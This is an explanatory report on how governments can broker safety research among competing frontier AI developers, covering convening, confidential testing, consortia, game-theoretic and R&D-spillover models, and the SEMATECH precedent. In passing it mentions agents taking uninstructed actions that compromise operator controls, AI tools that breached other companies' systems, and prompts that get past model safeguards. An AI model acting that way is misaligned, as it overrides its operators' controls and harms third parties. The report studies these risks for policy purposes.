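# How Governments Can Broker Safety Research Among Competing AI Developers

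## What does it mean for a government to broker safety research?

A government brokers safety research when it connects companies that would otherwise work separately, so that they can study the dangers of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems together or learn from one another's results. It may arrange meetings between the companies, pass findings between them, test their systems confidentially, host a joint organization, or resolve legal concerns that keep them from talking. Brokering does not include funding the research or ordering it.

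The companies are the frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write, program and answer questions, and increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Which models count as "frontier" changes over time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the declaration that governments signed at a summit in Bletchley, England, in November 2023, which applied the word to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

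Safety research is work on finding, measuring and reducing the ways an AI system can cause serious harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour. Much of this work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2024, British government testers examined whether models could help with cyber-attacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon, or act on their own in ways that people would find hard to control. They also tested whether users could use prompts to bypass the models' safeguards. Safety researchers also study the inner workings of models to explain their behaviour, and write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

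Two government bodies do most of the brokering discussed here. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most documents about it use the older name. The British body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is larger and sits inside the science ministry. It tests advanced models and does its own research.

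### Funding, regulation and purchasing

In its more familiar roles, a government can influence research by withdrawing funding, imposing penalties as a regulator, or buying elsewhere as a large customer. A broker has none of these powers, so it has to be useful enough that companies keep participating.

On paper, CAISI comes close to pure brokerage. NIST (2025) described it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and collaborative research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The British and Japanese institutes also began without regulatory powers, and Araujo and colleagues think this helped all three stay technical and avoid some political fights.

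In practice, government bodies combine brokering with other roles. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the federal government. A developer that works with CAISI as a broker therefore also deals with it as an adviser to a customer. UK AISI also awards research grants. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act, but also works on evaluations of general-purpose models and has technical partnerships with institutes that have no enforcement powers.

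Being part of government may give a body leverage even if it has no powers of its own. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes' place inside government probably helped them negotiate access to models, because a company that refused could expect stronger measures later. "Voluntary" cooperation can therefore involve varying degrees of pressure, and a developer's willingness to talk to a broker may depend a good deal on what it thinks the legislature will do if it refuses.

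### Five things a broker can do

The simplest way for a government to broker safety research is to convene developers. On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had signed a voluntary safety accord that September. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies promised to have an in-house team and an outside auditor check the safety of their models by the end of December, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The meeting was about controls, and the agenda that the White House described included no joint research. It still shows how convening can help, because a company that could have hired an auditor on its own could not have set a deadline for its competitors.

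A broker can also pass findings between firms. A company that discovers a weakness in its own safeguards may be more willing to tell an official than a rival. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that a body such as CAISI receive sensitive findings and distribute them as appropriate. In CSET's example, the body receives a report that a model has become better at hacking and passes it to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then prepare defences. The body could share findings with other developers in the same way.

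The guidance that has reached all developers so far is more general than a warning about a particular flaw. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while a company trains or evaluates AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and adds a category for near-misses. Firms need shared definitions like these before they can compare their incidents.

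Testing under confidentiality addresses a different obstacle, which is that each side holds something it will not show. The developer has an unreleased model, and the government has classified knowledge, such as of weapons design, that a tester may need to recognise a dangerous answer. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CSET cites this as a working partnership. The White House has since planned wider testing. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that officials had settled the details of voluntary tests of hacking ability, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

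A government can host a shared body that gives developers a permanent place to cooperate. The US AI Safety Institute launched a consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including universities, unions and nonprofits, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, opened it to new members and divided its work among six task groups, several of which focus on testing and measurement methods, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). A consortium this large is well suited to work on common measurement methods, but it is a poor place for a developer to describe an unpatched flaw.

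Finally, a government can give legal assurance. Outside researchers who probe a company's model for dangerous behaviour risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, so CSET recommends a safe harbour, meaning stated conditions under which the law would protect them. It also argues that agreed best practices would help clarify "reasonable care", the standard courts use to decide whether a company was negligent. Rival companies more often worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, and the authorities can reassure them by stating in advance which agreements they will not challenge.

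### Who runs the arrangement

Once several companies agree to cooperate, someone has to call the meetings, keep the records and settle disputes. *Modes of Network Governance*, by the organisation scholars Provan and Kenis, is the standard account of the options. It defines a network as three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own, and distinguishes three ways of running one. The members can govern it jointly, one member can lead, or a separate administrative organisation can exist solely to run the network, rather than to provide services as a member.

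They expect each form to work best under different conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for skills at network level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members govern jointly | High and widespread | Few | High | Low |
| One member leads | Low, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate; members monitor the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

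A government broker fits most naturally in the bottom row. Provan and Kenis say that the administrative body may be a government entity, and that governments generally set one up when a network first forms, to support its growth through targeted funding or help in bringing members together. The fit is looser for an institute with its own laboratories, such as UK AISI, which takes part in the research it helps coordinate and is therefore partly a leading member. Provan and Kenis associate that form with efficiency, but also with members losing commitment as the network comes to serve the leader's needs. Developers might reasonably wonder whether a government laboratory will put its own research questions ahead of theirs.

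Judged by their number alone, the frontier developers hardly need a broker, since Provan and Kenis think joint governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations. The other conditions favour different forms of governance. Some of the work requires skills that no developer has in-house, such as testing against classified data, which favours a separate body. Trust between commercial rivals is probably low, which favours governance by a leading member. A separate body also needs members who broadly agree on the network's purpose, and Provan and Kenis warn that organisations with similar purposes can find it harder to cooperate when competition makes them reluctant to share. A government broker therefore seems most likely to succeed on narrow goals that rivals already have in common, such as keeping agents from breaking into other people's computers.

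All this is theory, and many of the article's examples come from health and social services. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a later review of the empirical papers that cite the article, found that the framework had become an established research agenda over 15 years. This shows that researchers use the framework widely, which is weaker support for it than a record of correct predictions would be.

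### Counting the links

The practical attraction of a broker is easiest to see by counting agreements. Suppose five developers each have findings that the other four could use. If every pair signs its own agreement, each firm negotiates four, and halving the total avoids counting any agreement twice:

n(n − 1)/2 = (5 × 4)/2 = 10

If each firm signs a single agreement with a broker, five firms need only five agreements. A broker doesn't reduce the number for three firms, which need three agreements either way, but ten firms need 10 agreements instead of the 45 required if every pair signs one. Provan and Kenis make the same point about the burden of governing a growing network. They call the increase exponential, but it grows with the square of the number of members.

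The comparison slightly overstates the broker's advantage, because the five firms could also sign a single common agreement. But each firm would still have to trust the other four with its secrets, which makes ten relationships again. A broker can reduce that number too, if it removes anything that would identify the source or help a competitor before passing a finding on.

To broker safety research, a government has to pass findings on to other developers. Five developers form ten pairs, so there are twenty possible one-way flows of information between them. If each developer has an agreement to report to an official who tells nobody, the government learns from all five, but none of those twenty flows takes place. NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuing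 exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. A reporting scheme can therefore work as designed without any developer learning what happened at the others.

There is some reason to worry about how well the American arrangement shares findings. In September 2026 the White House had still not released the testing framework it settled in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a centre that had stopped publishing its research. Officials could still be passing findings to developers in private, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

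A hub is also a single point of failure. If the broker stalls, all five links fail, whereas if one of ten pairwise agreements lapses, the other nine remain. The same AP report put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026 and the next after a few months, and it had no permanent head in November.

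### The alternative of compulsion

Developers don't have to deal with a broker, and the one with the most alarming result may have the strongest reason to stay away. One answer is to make cooperation mandatory. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, starts from something close to brokerage, in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. But it dismisses a White House meeting as "tea and biscuits" and would compel the companies to cooperate in a public-private venture overseen by officials from the Department of Energy or a civilian agency such as NIST. Low-risk work could continue freely. Developers of models somewhat beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, would have to disclose their plans and accept testing and outside audits. The largest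 training runs could take place only in secure government data centres cut off from outside networks.

The argument for going this far is that the market leaves some research undone. Companies have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that is easier to understand but performs worse, and deliberately training a model to misbehave, to study how it fails, may be too dangerous for a private firm. A broker cannot make anyone do either. The drawback is that the venture would advance the technology as well as secure it. It would build models far more powerful than private firms could justify economically, some of them possibly dangerous, and it would knowingly risk producing a superintelligence by accident so that researchers could see the danger early, under controlled conditions.

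The venture would not count as a network in Provan and Kenis's terms, because they exclude joint ventures and define a network's members as legally independent. Compulsion alone would not rule it out, since they accept that governments may mandate networks.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt both courses. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an internationally agreed halt to frontier development. They think a US national project, in which the government itself races for control of AI, carries a high risk of war and of losing control of the systems. They think continued private development under light government intervention carries an equally high risk of losing control and a higher risk of misuse, and they have seen no credible account of how it could stay stable. Brokerage falls under this second course.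 They list as an open research question which light measures could coordinate domestic developers and reduce the race between them.

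## Why do rival developers share safety findings, and why do they hold back?

A broker relies on developers' existing reasons for sharing safety findings. One reason is that an accident at any developer could hurt all of them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) imagines an AI accident that would damage the whole industry's reputation, and calls it an "AI Three Mile Island" after the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant. A developer therefore also protects itself when it shares findings that help a competitor avoid such an accident.

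Sharing also saves work. Two developers that separately build the same test duplicate the expense, and both may overlook the same danger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes what developers could gain by working together directly. Testing one another's models would help them find dangerous behaviour their own staff had missed. Disclosing incidents and near-misses would let them avoid one another's mistakes, and pooling computing power would help smaller developers run demanding tests.

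But a developer can free-ride, enjoying many of these benefits without contributing. It gains from the industry's good reputation whether or not it helped to build it, and it can use published safety methods that competitors paid to develop. Economists call these unpaid benefits to competitors spillovers. Trout expects developers to do too little safety research, partly because the spillovers are considerable and partly because the research has high upfront fixed costs.

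Much of the harm from AI would also fall on people who are neither developers nor their customers. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this example and says that companies may therefore have too little incentive to invest in reducing harm. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

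Sharing a safety finding can give away commercial secrets. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe that research ideas, results, data and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and technical infrastructure. Some findings also make models more capable, so sharing them improves competitors' products. Developers may also fear antitrust action, losing researchers to a partner, or losing customers to a faster rival.

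### When sharing pays

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, treat the problem as a game in which two companies each choose whether to cooperate, which means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to share a finding.

Let p be the probability, in the developer's view, that its competitor will share. There are four possible outcomes for the developer. It receives S if both share, E (for "exposed") if it shares and the competitor does not, F (for "free-ride") if it keeps quiet while the competitor shares, and N if neither shares. It should share if

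pS + (1 − p)E > pF + (1 − p)N

Each of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify changes one of these quantities in favour of sharing:

- High trust: the developer thinks it likely that its competitor will share too (a higher p).
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if both share (a higher S).
- Low exposure: it loses little if it shares and the competitor does not (a higher E).
- Low advantage: it gains little by keeping quiet while the competitor shares (a lower F).
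- Shared downside: it does badly if neither shares (a lower N).

Suppose, for illustration, that S = 3, E = −1, F = 4 and N = 0. If the competitor shares, the developer gets 4 by keeping quiet and only 3 by sharing. If the competitor keeps quiet, the developer loses 1 by sharing and nothing by keeping quiet. The developer therefore does better by keeping quiet, however much it trusts its competitor, even though both would be better off if both shared than if neither did.

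Now suppose the payoff from free-riding, F, falls from 4 to 2. Sharing is then the better choice if p is greater than 1/2. If the loss from being the only one to share also shrinks from 1 to 0.25, p only has to exceed 1/5. When F is 4, trust makes no difference, so a broker that only helps competitors trust one another may achieve nothing if free-riding still has a higher payoff than sharing.

Developers face this choice repeatedly, which should make cooperation easier, because a company that withholds a finding can expect its competitors to withhold theirs later. Askell and colleagues also expect that when one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that a loss of trust can spread in the same way. They suggest that companies open up gradually, so that neither has much to gain by backing out at any one step. Close competition makes cooperation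 harder, since a small advantage is worth more to a company whose rival is just behind.

Askell and colleagues assume that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also admit that cooperation in practice comes in degrees, and that a company may be unable to tell whether a competitor has kept its word. This is an especially serious problem for sharing safety findings, because nobody outside a company can see a finding it has kept to itself.

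### Three kinds of finding

The factors give different answers for different findings. The entries in this table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Factor | Vulnerability common to several models | Evaluation method | Training technique that makes models safer and better |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Hard to achieve, because a leak would help attackers | Easier, because there is less to betray | Hard to achieve, because competitors can hide their best techniques |
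| Shared upside | Large | Moderate | Large for safety, smaller for profit |
| Low exposure | Poor until every developer has a fix | Good for most subjects | Poor |
| Low advantage | Good | Good | Poor |
| Shared downside | Large | Moderate | Moderate |

Vulnerabilities often affect more than one model or provider, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of several companies' models. Once the developer has protected its own model, it gains little by keeping the prompt secret. If attackers use it on a competitor's model and cause serious harm, the whole industry may suffer.

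Developers hold back mainly because a report of a vulnerability also shows attackers how to exploit it until everyone has a fix. Software companies have dealt with this problem for about three decades. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately so they can fix it before the public learns of it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a widely used guide to doing this when many companies are involved. AI models are harder to deal with because they behave probabilistically, so a developer may struggle to tell whether it has really fixed a flaw.

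Evaluation methods are usually safer to share, because a test measures a model without improving it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reaches this view in a study of rival states, mainly the United States and China. States differ from two American companies in having military secrets to protect, but the technical risks are much the same.

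The exception is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model so that a test does not underestimate it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. This is as useful in a product as in an evaluation, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. A numerical test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to build a model with that ability, by showing them whether they are making progress.

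The risk of joint testing therefore depends largely on what is being tested. Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluating a model's hacking ability may require partners to reveal sensitive information, while testing for false or biased answers need not. They think rivals can agree even more easily on protocols (written procedures and best practices), because these mostly record what everyone already knows. The definition of a "control incident" in NIST's October guidance is an example.

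A training technique that makes models both safer and better is the hardest of the three to share. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and also makes it more useful. A developer that shared such a technique would give up the chance to have a better product than its competitors.

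There is also a safety argument against sharing a technique that makes models more capable. If more capable models are more dangerous, spreading the technique could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Bucknall and colleagues note that this may be a reason not to do some research at all. But a developer that keeps an important safety technique secret leaves its competitors more likely to cause an accident that damages them all. Whether sharing reduces risk overall depends on how much the technique improves safety and how much it improves capability, which may be hard to know before other developers have tried it.

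### How spillovers affect research

Sharing findings also affects how much research companies do in the first place. The standard starting point is a model by the economists d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, of two firms that sell the same product and can do research to make it more cheaply.

The firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂, which add up to Q, and the market price is a − bQ. Here a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is the amount by which the price falls for each extra unit on the market. Without research, each unit costs A to make. Firm 1 does an amount of research x₁ and firm 2 an amount x₂. The spillover, β, is the share of the benefit of one firm's research that reaches the other without payment, and it lies between 0 and 1. Firm 1's cost per unit is then

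A − x₁ − βx₂

Research costs firm 1 an amount γx₁²/2, where a higher γ means that research is more expensive. Because the formula squares x₁, twice as much research costs four times as much. Firm 1's profit is its sales minus its production and research costs:

(a − bQ)q₁ − (A − x₁ − βx₂)q₁ − γx₁²/2

The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin solve the second step first. For given amounts of research, and with each firm responding as well as it can to the other, firm 1 produces

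q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The term (2β − 1)x₂ shows how firm 2's research affects firm 1. Some of the benefit spills over and lowers firm 1's costs, but the research also lowers firm 2's own costs, making it a tougher competitor. Firm 1 gains overall if β is greater than 1/2, and loses if β is less than 1/2 because the added competition then outweighs the spillover.

A firm that chooses its research alone ignores this effect on its competitor. The amount of research per firm is then

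(a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the firms choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, the amount per firm is

(a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

When β is exactly 1/2, firms do the same amount of research whether they decide together or separately. Firms that decide together do less when β is lower, because each firm's research hurts the other, and more when β is higher, because it helps the other.

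With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, a firm that acts alone does (10 × 1.8)/(9 − 1.8 × 1.2) = 2.63 units of research when β = 0.2. The table gives the other results and shows how much both firms' research lowers the cost of each unit of output.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, chosen alone | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Fall in unit cost, chosen alone | Fall in unit cost, chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
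| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 |

The original unit cost A has to be at least 5.63 in this example, since otherwise the largest reduction would make the cost negative.

Suppose a broker helps firms share findings, so that β rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but each firm still decides alone how much research to do. Each firm then does a third less research, and its research bill drops from 6.93 to 3.08. Its unit cost still falls by 3.16, as before, because it learns more from its competitor. The firms save money but make no extra progress unless the broker also gets them to plan their research together, in which case the fall in unit cost rises to 5.63.

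The model also gives a reason to be careful when competitors are keen to plan research together. Joint planning can never lower their combined profit, because they could always choose the amounts they would have chosen separately. They would therefore welcome it even at a spillover (β) of 0.2, where it makes them cut their research from 2.63 to 1.59. At a spillover of 0.8, also agreeing on how much to produce would raise their research further, to 3.78 units each, but would cut total output from 10.42 to 8.40. Customers would then be worse off than without any cooperation, when total output would be 8.77.

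A broker can influence β only up to a point. The erratum to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) explains that β depends partly on the type of research, since general findings spread more easily than work on a specific application, and partly on how standardised the product is. It also depends on the agreement between the firms, and firms that communicate perfectly, for example through integrated laboratories, would reach β = 1. A broker can change the agreement more easily than the other two factors.

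The model covers research that cuts a firm's own costs and leaves out harm to outsiders, so it should not be taken as a forecast for AI safety. A safeguard that stops an AI model from helping someone make a weapon may save the developer nothing, in which case no value of β would give the developer a reason to build it. The model fits best where a safety technique also improves the product. It also assumes just two identical firms, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin themselves call their analysis very partial.

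A more recent model, from Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), includes safety directly. In it, one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, but an agency's own training helps only that agency. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. This agrees with the older model, in which firms also do more research alone than together when spillovers are small.

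The provider's safety training benefits every agency, but the provider negotiates its fee with each one separately and captures only part of the value, so it may invest too little. The agencies would sometimes be willing to pay for more as a group, but separate negotiations prevent them from doing so.

Tsoy's model has a single provider, so it cannot show how rivalry between frontier developers affects safety. It also excludes catastrophic risks. Trout finds far more evidence that companies neglect catastrophes that harm outsiders than that they neglect frequent, minor accidents and product failures. Brokerage is therefore likely to matter most for rare and severe dangers, where customers give developers the least reason to act.

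### What a broker can change

Meetings convened by a broker mainly help developers trust each other. Regular meetings let companies learn that their competitors have the same concerns, and let them start with small disclosures. But meetings do little to make free-riding less profitable, so companies are more likely to agree on common definitions and test methods than to share valuable training techniques.

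A broker that carries findings between developers can reduce their exposure. It can edit out sensitive details, and it can collect a finding from every developer before passing any on. Nobody then has to disclose first, and a company that contributes nothing receives nothing. In the game above, this would remove both the loss from sharing alone and the gain from free-riding. But the broker would need the technical skill to recognise when a company had handed over something trivial and kept back its best work.

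The threat to exclude free-riders is also hard to carry out when a finding is urgent. Withholding a warning about a dangerous vulnerability from a company that had not contributed would put that company's users, and perhaps many other people, at risk. Developers know this, so they may expect to receive the most important warnings even if they contribute nothing. The threat is more believable for evaluation methods, where a delay usually does less harm.

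Dual-use training techniques make a model both safer and more capable, so a developer that shares one may help its competitors build better products. A broker could remove the commercially valuable details, but these may be the same details that improve safety, and without them there might be nothing useful left to share.

A broker that tests models directly and confidentially can find some weaknesses without relying on what developers choose to report. It can also use sensitive tests without giving them to the developers. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on testing environments that keep the test data private. Testing can show that one model is safer than another, but not how its developer made it safer.

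Members of a shared research body can plan research together as well as exchange results. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, this combination produces more research when spillovers are high. General work on how to measure dangerous behaviour would suit such a body better than work on a particular product. Members might still use the body as a reason to spend less on safety themselves, a possibility that economists have examined at SEMATECH, an American semiconductor consortium. They could also withhold their most valuable techniques.

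Legal assurance helps companies that already want to cooperate. Felstead thinks the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter them, even if their fears are mistaken. But removing that fear does not give a company a reason to share what it would rather keep to itself.

None of these functions holds a developer accountable for the harm its models do to outsiders. That takes liability, regulation or some other penalty, and cooperation may work better when developers face such a penalty. Askell and colleagues compare two industry programmes, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. The nuclear programme is generally considered more successful, and they suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

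## What did earlier government-brokered collaborations achieve?

American officials have brought competing companies together before, in semiconductors, defence research and aviation. Each of these efforts also used public money, so none was pure brokerage. They still show what kinds of knowledge rivals will share and how hard it is to tell afterwards whether the sharing worked.

### SEMATECH and what chipmakers would share

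Japan's chipmakers overtook America's in 1985, and Americans began to worry that weapons would depend on foreign semiconductors. The American industry's trade association asked the government to support collective action, a step the National Academies describe as unusual. In August 1987 a group of companies founded SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", to improve how they made chips. Its 14 members included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80% of American chip manufacturing capacity, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

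The Department of Defense paid about half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million, and member companies paid the rest. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the rules. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it did not design them or limit members' spending on their own research. Only American-owned companies could join. A 1984 law had already relaxed antitrust limits on joint research.

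The minimum and maximum fees made membership relatively expensive for small firms. A company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2% of that, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. T.J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, complained of an "exclusive country club", according to MIT Technology Review (2011). GAO interviewed executives at ten manufacturers outside SEMATECH, and most said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the minimum fee. The ten companies had generally gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, though five of the executives thought it was doing the American industry at least moderate good.

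Members also lent SEMATECH their engineers. About 220 of its 400 technical staff came from member companies and stayed in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months. According to the National Academies, William Spencer, who led SEMATECH in the 1990s, said that companies had to be convinced to send their best people, and that those people had to see how the move would help their careers.

Executives at the member companies rated the quality of the staff they lent to SEMATECH as "high" or "very high", though they were judging engineers their own companies had chosen. GAO also interviewed 19 of the 79 engineers who had returned to their companies between June 1990 and May 1991. Fourteen called their time at SEMATECH valuable or very valuable, and 13 said the same about its effect on their careers. Several executives thought that technology spread most easily through personal contact. The Advisory Council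 on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) had expected returning engineers to bring back practical knowledge as well as technical results.

The founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside SEMATECH, where members would develop advanced manufacturing methods together in a shared factory. In 1989 they began putting much more money into the American companies that supplied chipmakers with equipment and materials. Projects with equipment makers received less than $30 million that year and about $130 million of a $233 million budget two years later. SEMATECH stopped working on the testing and packaging of finished chips, and by 1992 it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

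Accounts differ on the reason for this change. GAO cites an internal study that found members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Sales that low threatened the suppliers' survival. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, write that the original aim, developing the next generation of manufacturing technology, was hard to achieve, and that the more modest aims that replaced it produced significant results. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, say the main reason was that chipmakers did not want to share the manufacturing processes that gave them an advantage over one another.

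All three explanations could be true, but the last matters most for a would-be broker. The members had a common foreign rival and a government paying half the bill, yet they kept their most valuable methods to themselves. They found it easier to cooperate on equipment because it was something they all bought rather than sold.

Under the new agenda, secrecy became the suppliers' concern, because they worried that their designs would reach competing suppliers through SEMATECH. SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally letting them own any resulting inventions.

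The chipmakers still learned from one another. Many discovered they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems, according to GAO. They also developed common methods for evaluating new equipment, which one member said would not have happened if they had kept working alone. A company loses nothing by sharing a secret its competitors already know, but it needs some way to compare knowledge with them to find out that they know it. AI developers may also hold some of the same secrets as their competitors, such as which safeguards fail.

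### Who left, and who kept paying

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had drifted from developing better ways to make chips towards funding equipment companies. That shift made cooperation easier for most members, but it removed these three companies' reason for joining.

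*How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that SEMATECH failed because of its rules on who could use its results. At first, members had exclusive rights to license its findings for two years, and suppliers had to wait a year before selling jointly developed equipment to non-members. SEMATECH later dropped both rules, and IFP says members then felt shortchanged and stopped paying.

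The loss of these privileges may have made membership less attractive, but members contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before, according to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003). This makes it hard to argue that SEMATECH failed because members stopped paying. Flamm and Wang consider the increase the only certain evidence that a substantial share of the members found SEMATECH worth the money.

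A safety consortium would find it harder to reserve its results for members, because withholding a safeguard could put people at risk, whereas a chipmaker that waited a year for better equipment lost some profit.

It is much less clear whether SEMATECH revived the American industry. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production. The industry also recovered its market share. But the dollar had fallen sharply, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery.

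Chipmakers collaborated without public money on SEMATECH's first international subsidiary, the International 300mm Initiative. They founded it in 1995 to prepare for larger silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Its 13 members came from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. Ham and colleagues explain that Intel and IBM had each led an earlier move to larger wafers and found that the cost outweighed the benefit of being first. The new equipment would probably cost more than $10 billion to develop, compared with roughly $1 billion for the previous generation.

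No company wanted to go first again, so they had little to lose by agreeing on standards. Factories had used ten different systems for carrying the previous size of wafer, but the initiative and its Japanese counterpart agreed to accept only two for the new size. The members also kept the cost down to $26 million for the first 18 months, or about $2 million each, although early plans had included figures as high as $100 million a year. The initiative tested equipment and left suppliers to pay for developing it.

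### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow also tried to measure whether joining SEMATECH changed a company's total research spending, including its membership fee. They used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members because it was limited to companies whose main business was semiconductors.

The simple averages show research spending as a share of sales:

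| | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other companies | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' spending rose by 0.9 percentage points, while other companies' spending rose by 3.9. But new companies that spent heavily on research may have replaced older ones that spent less, which would raise the average for non-members even if no company changed its behaviour. Irwin and Klenow therefore used a regression to estimate the effect of membership while holding constant each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year.

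One study estimated that SEMATECH membership reduced companies' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. In 1991, the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6%. If membership lowered this share by 1.4 points, the midpoint of the range, they would have spent 12% without it, or about $2.5 billion. The reduction was therefore roughly $300 million a year.

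Irwin and Klenow think less duplication best explains the drop in spending. If SEMATECH had mainly got companies to pay for research that each would otherwise have left to its rivals, their total spending should have risen. If they were sharing results that each would otherwise have paid for separately, it should have fallen, because they could learn as much as before for less money.

They set this out in a simple model. In slightly simplified notation, a member's useful research, E, is

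E = I + 2θS

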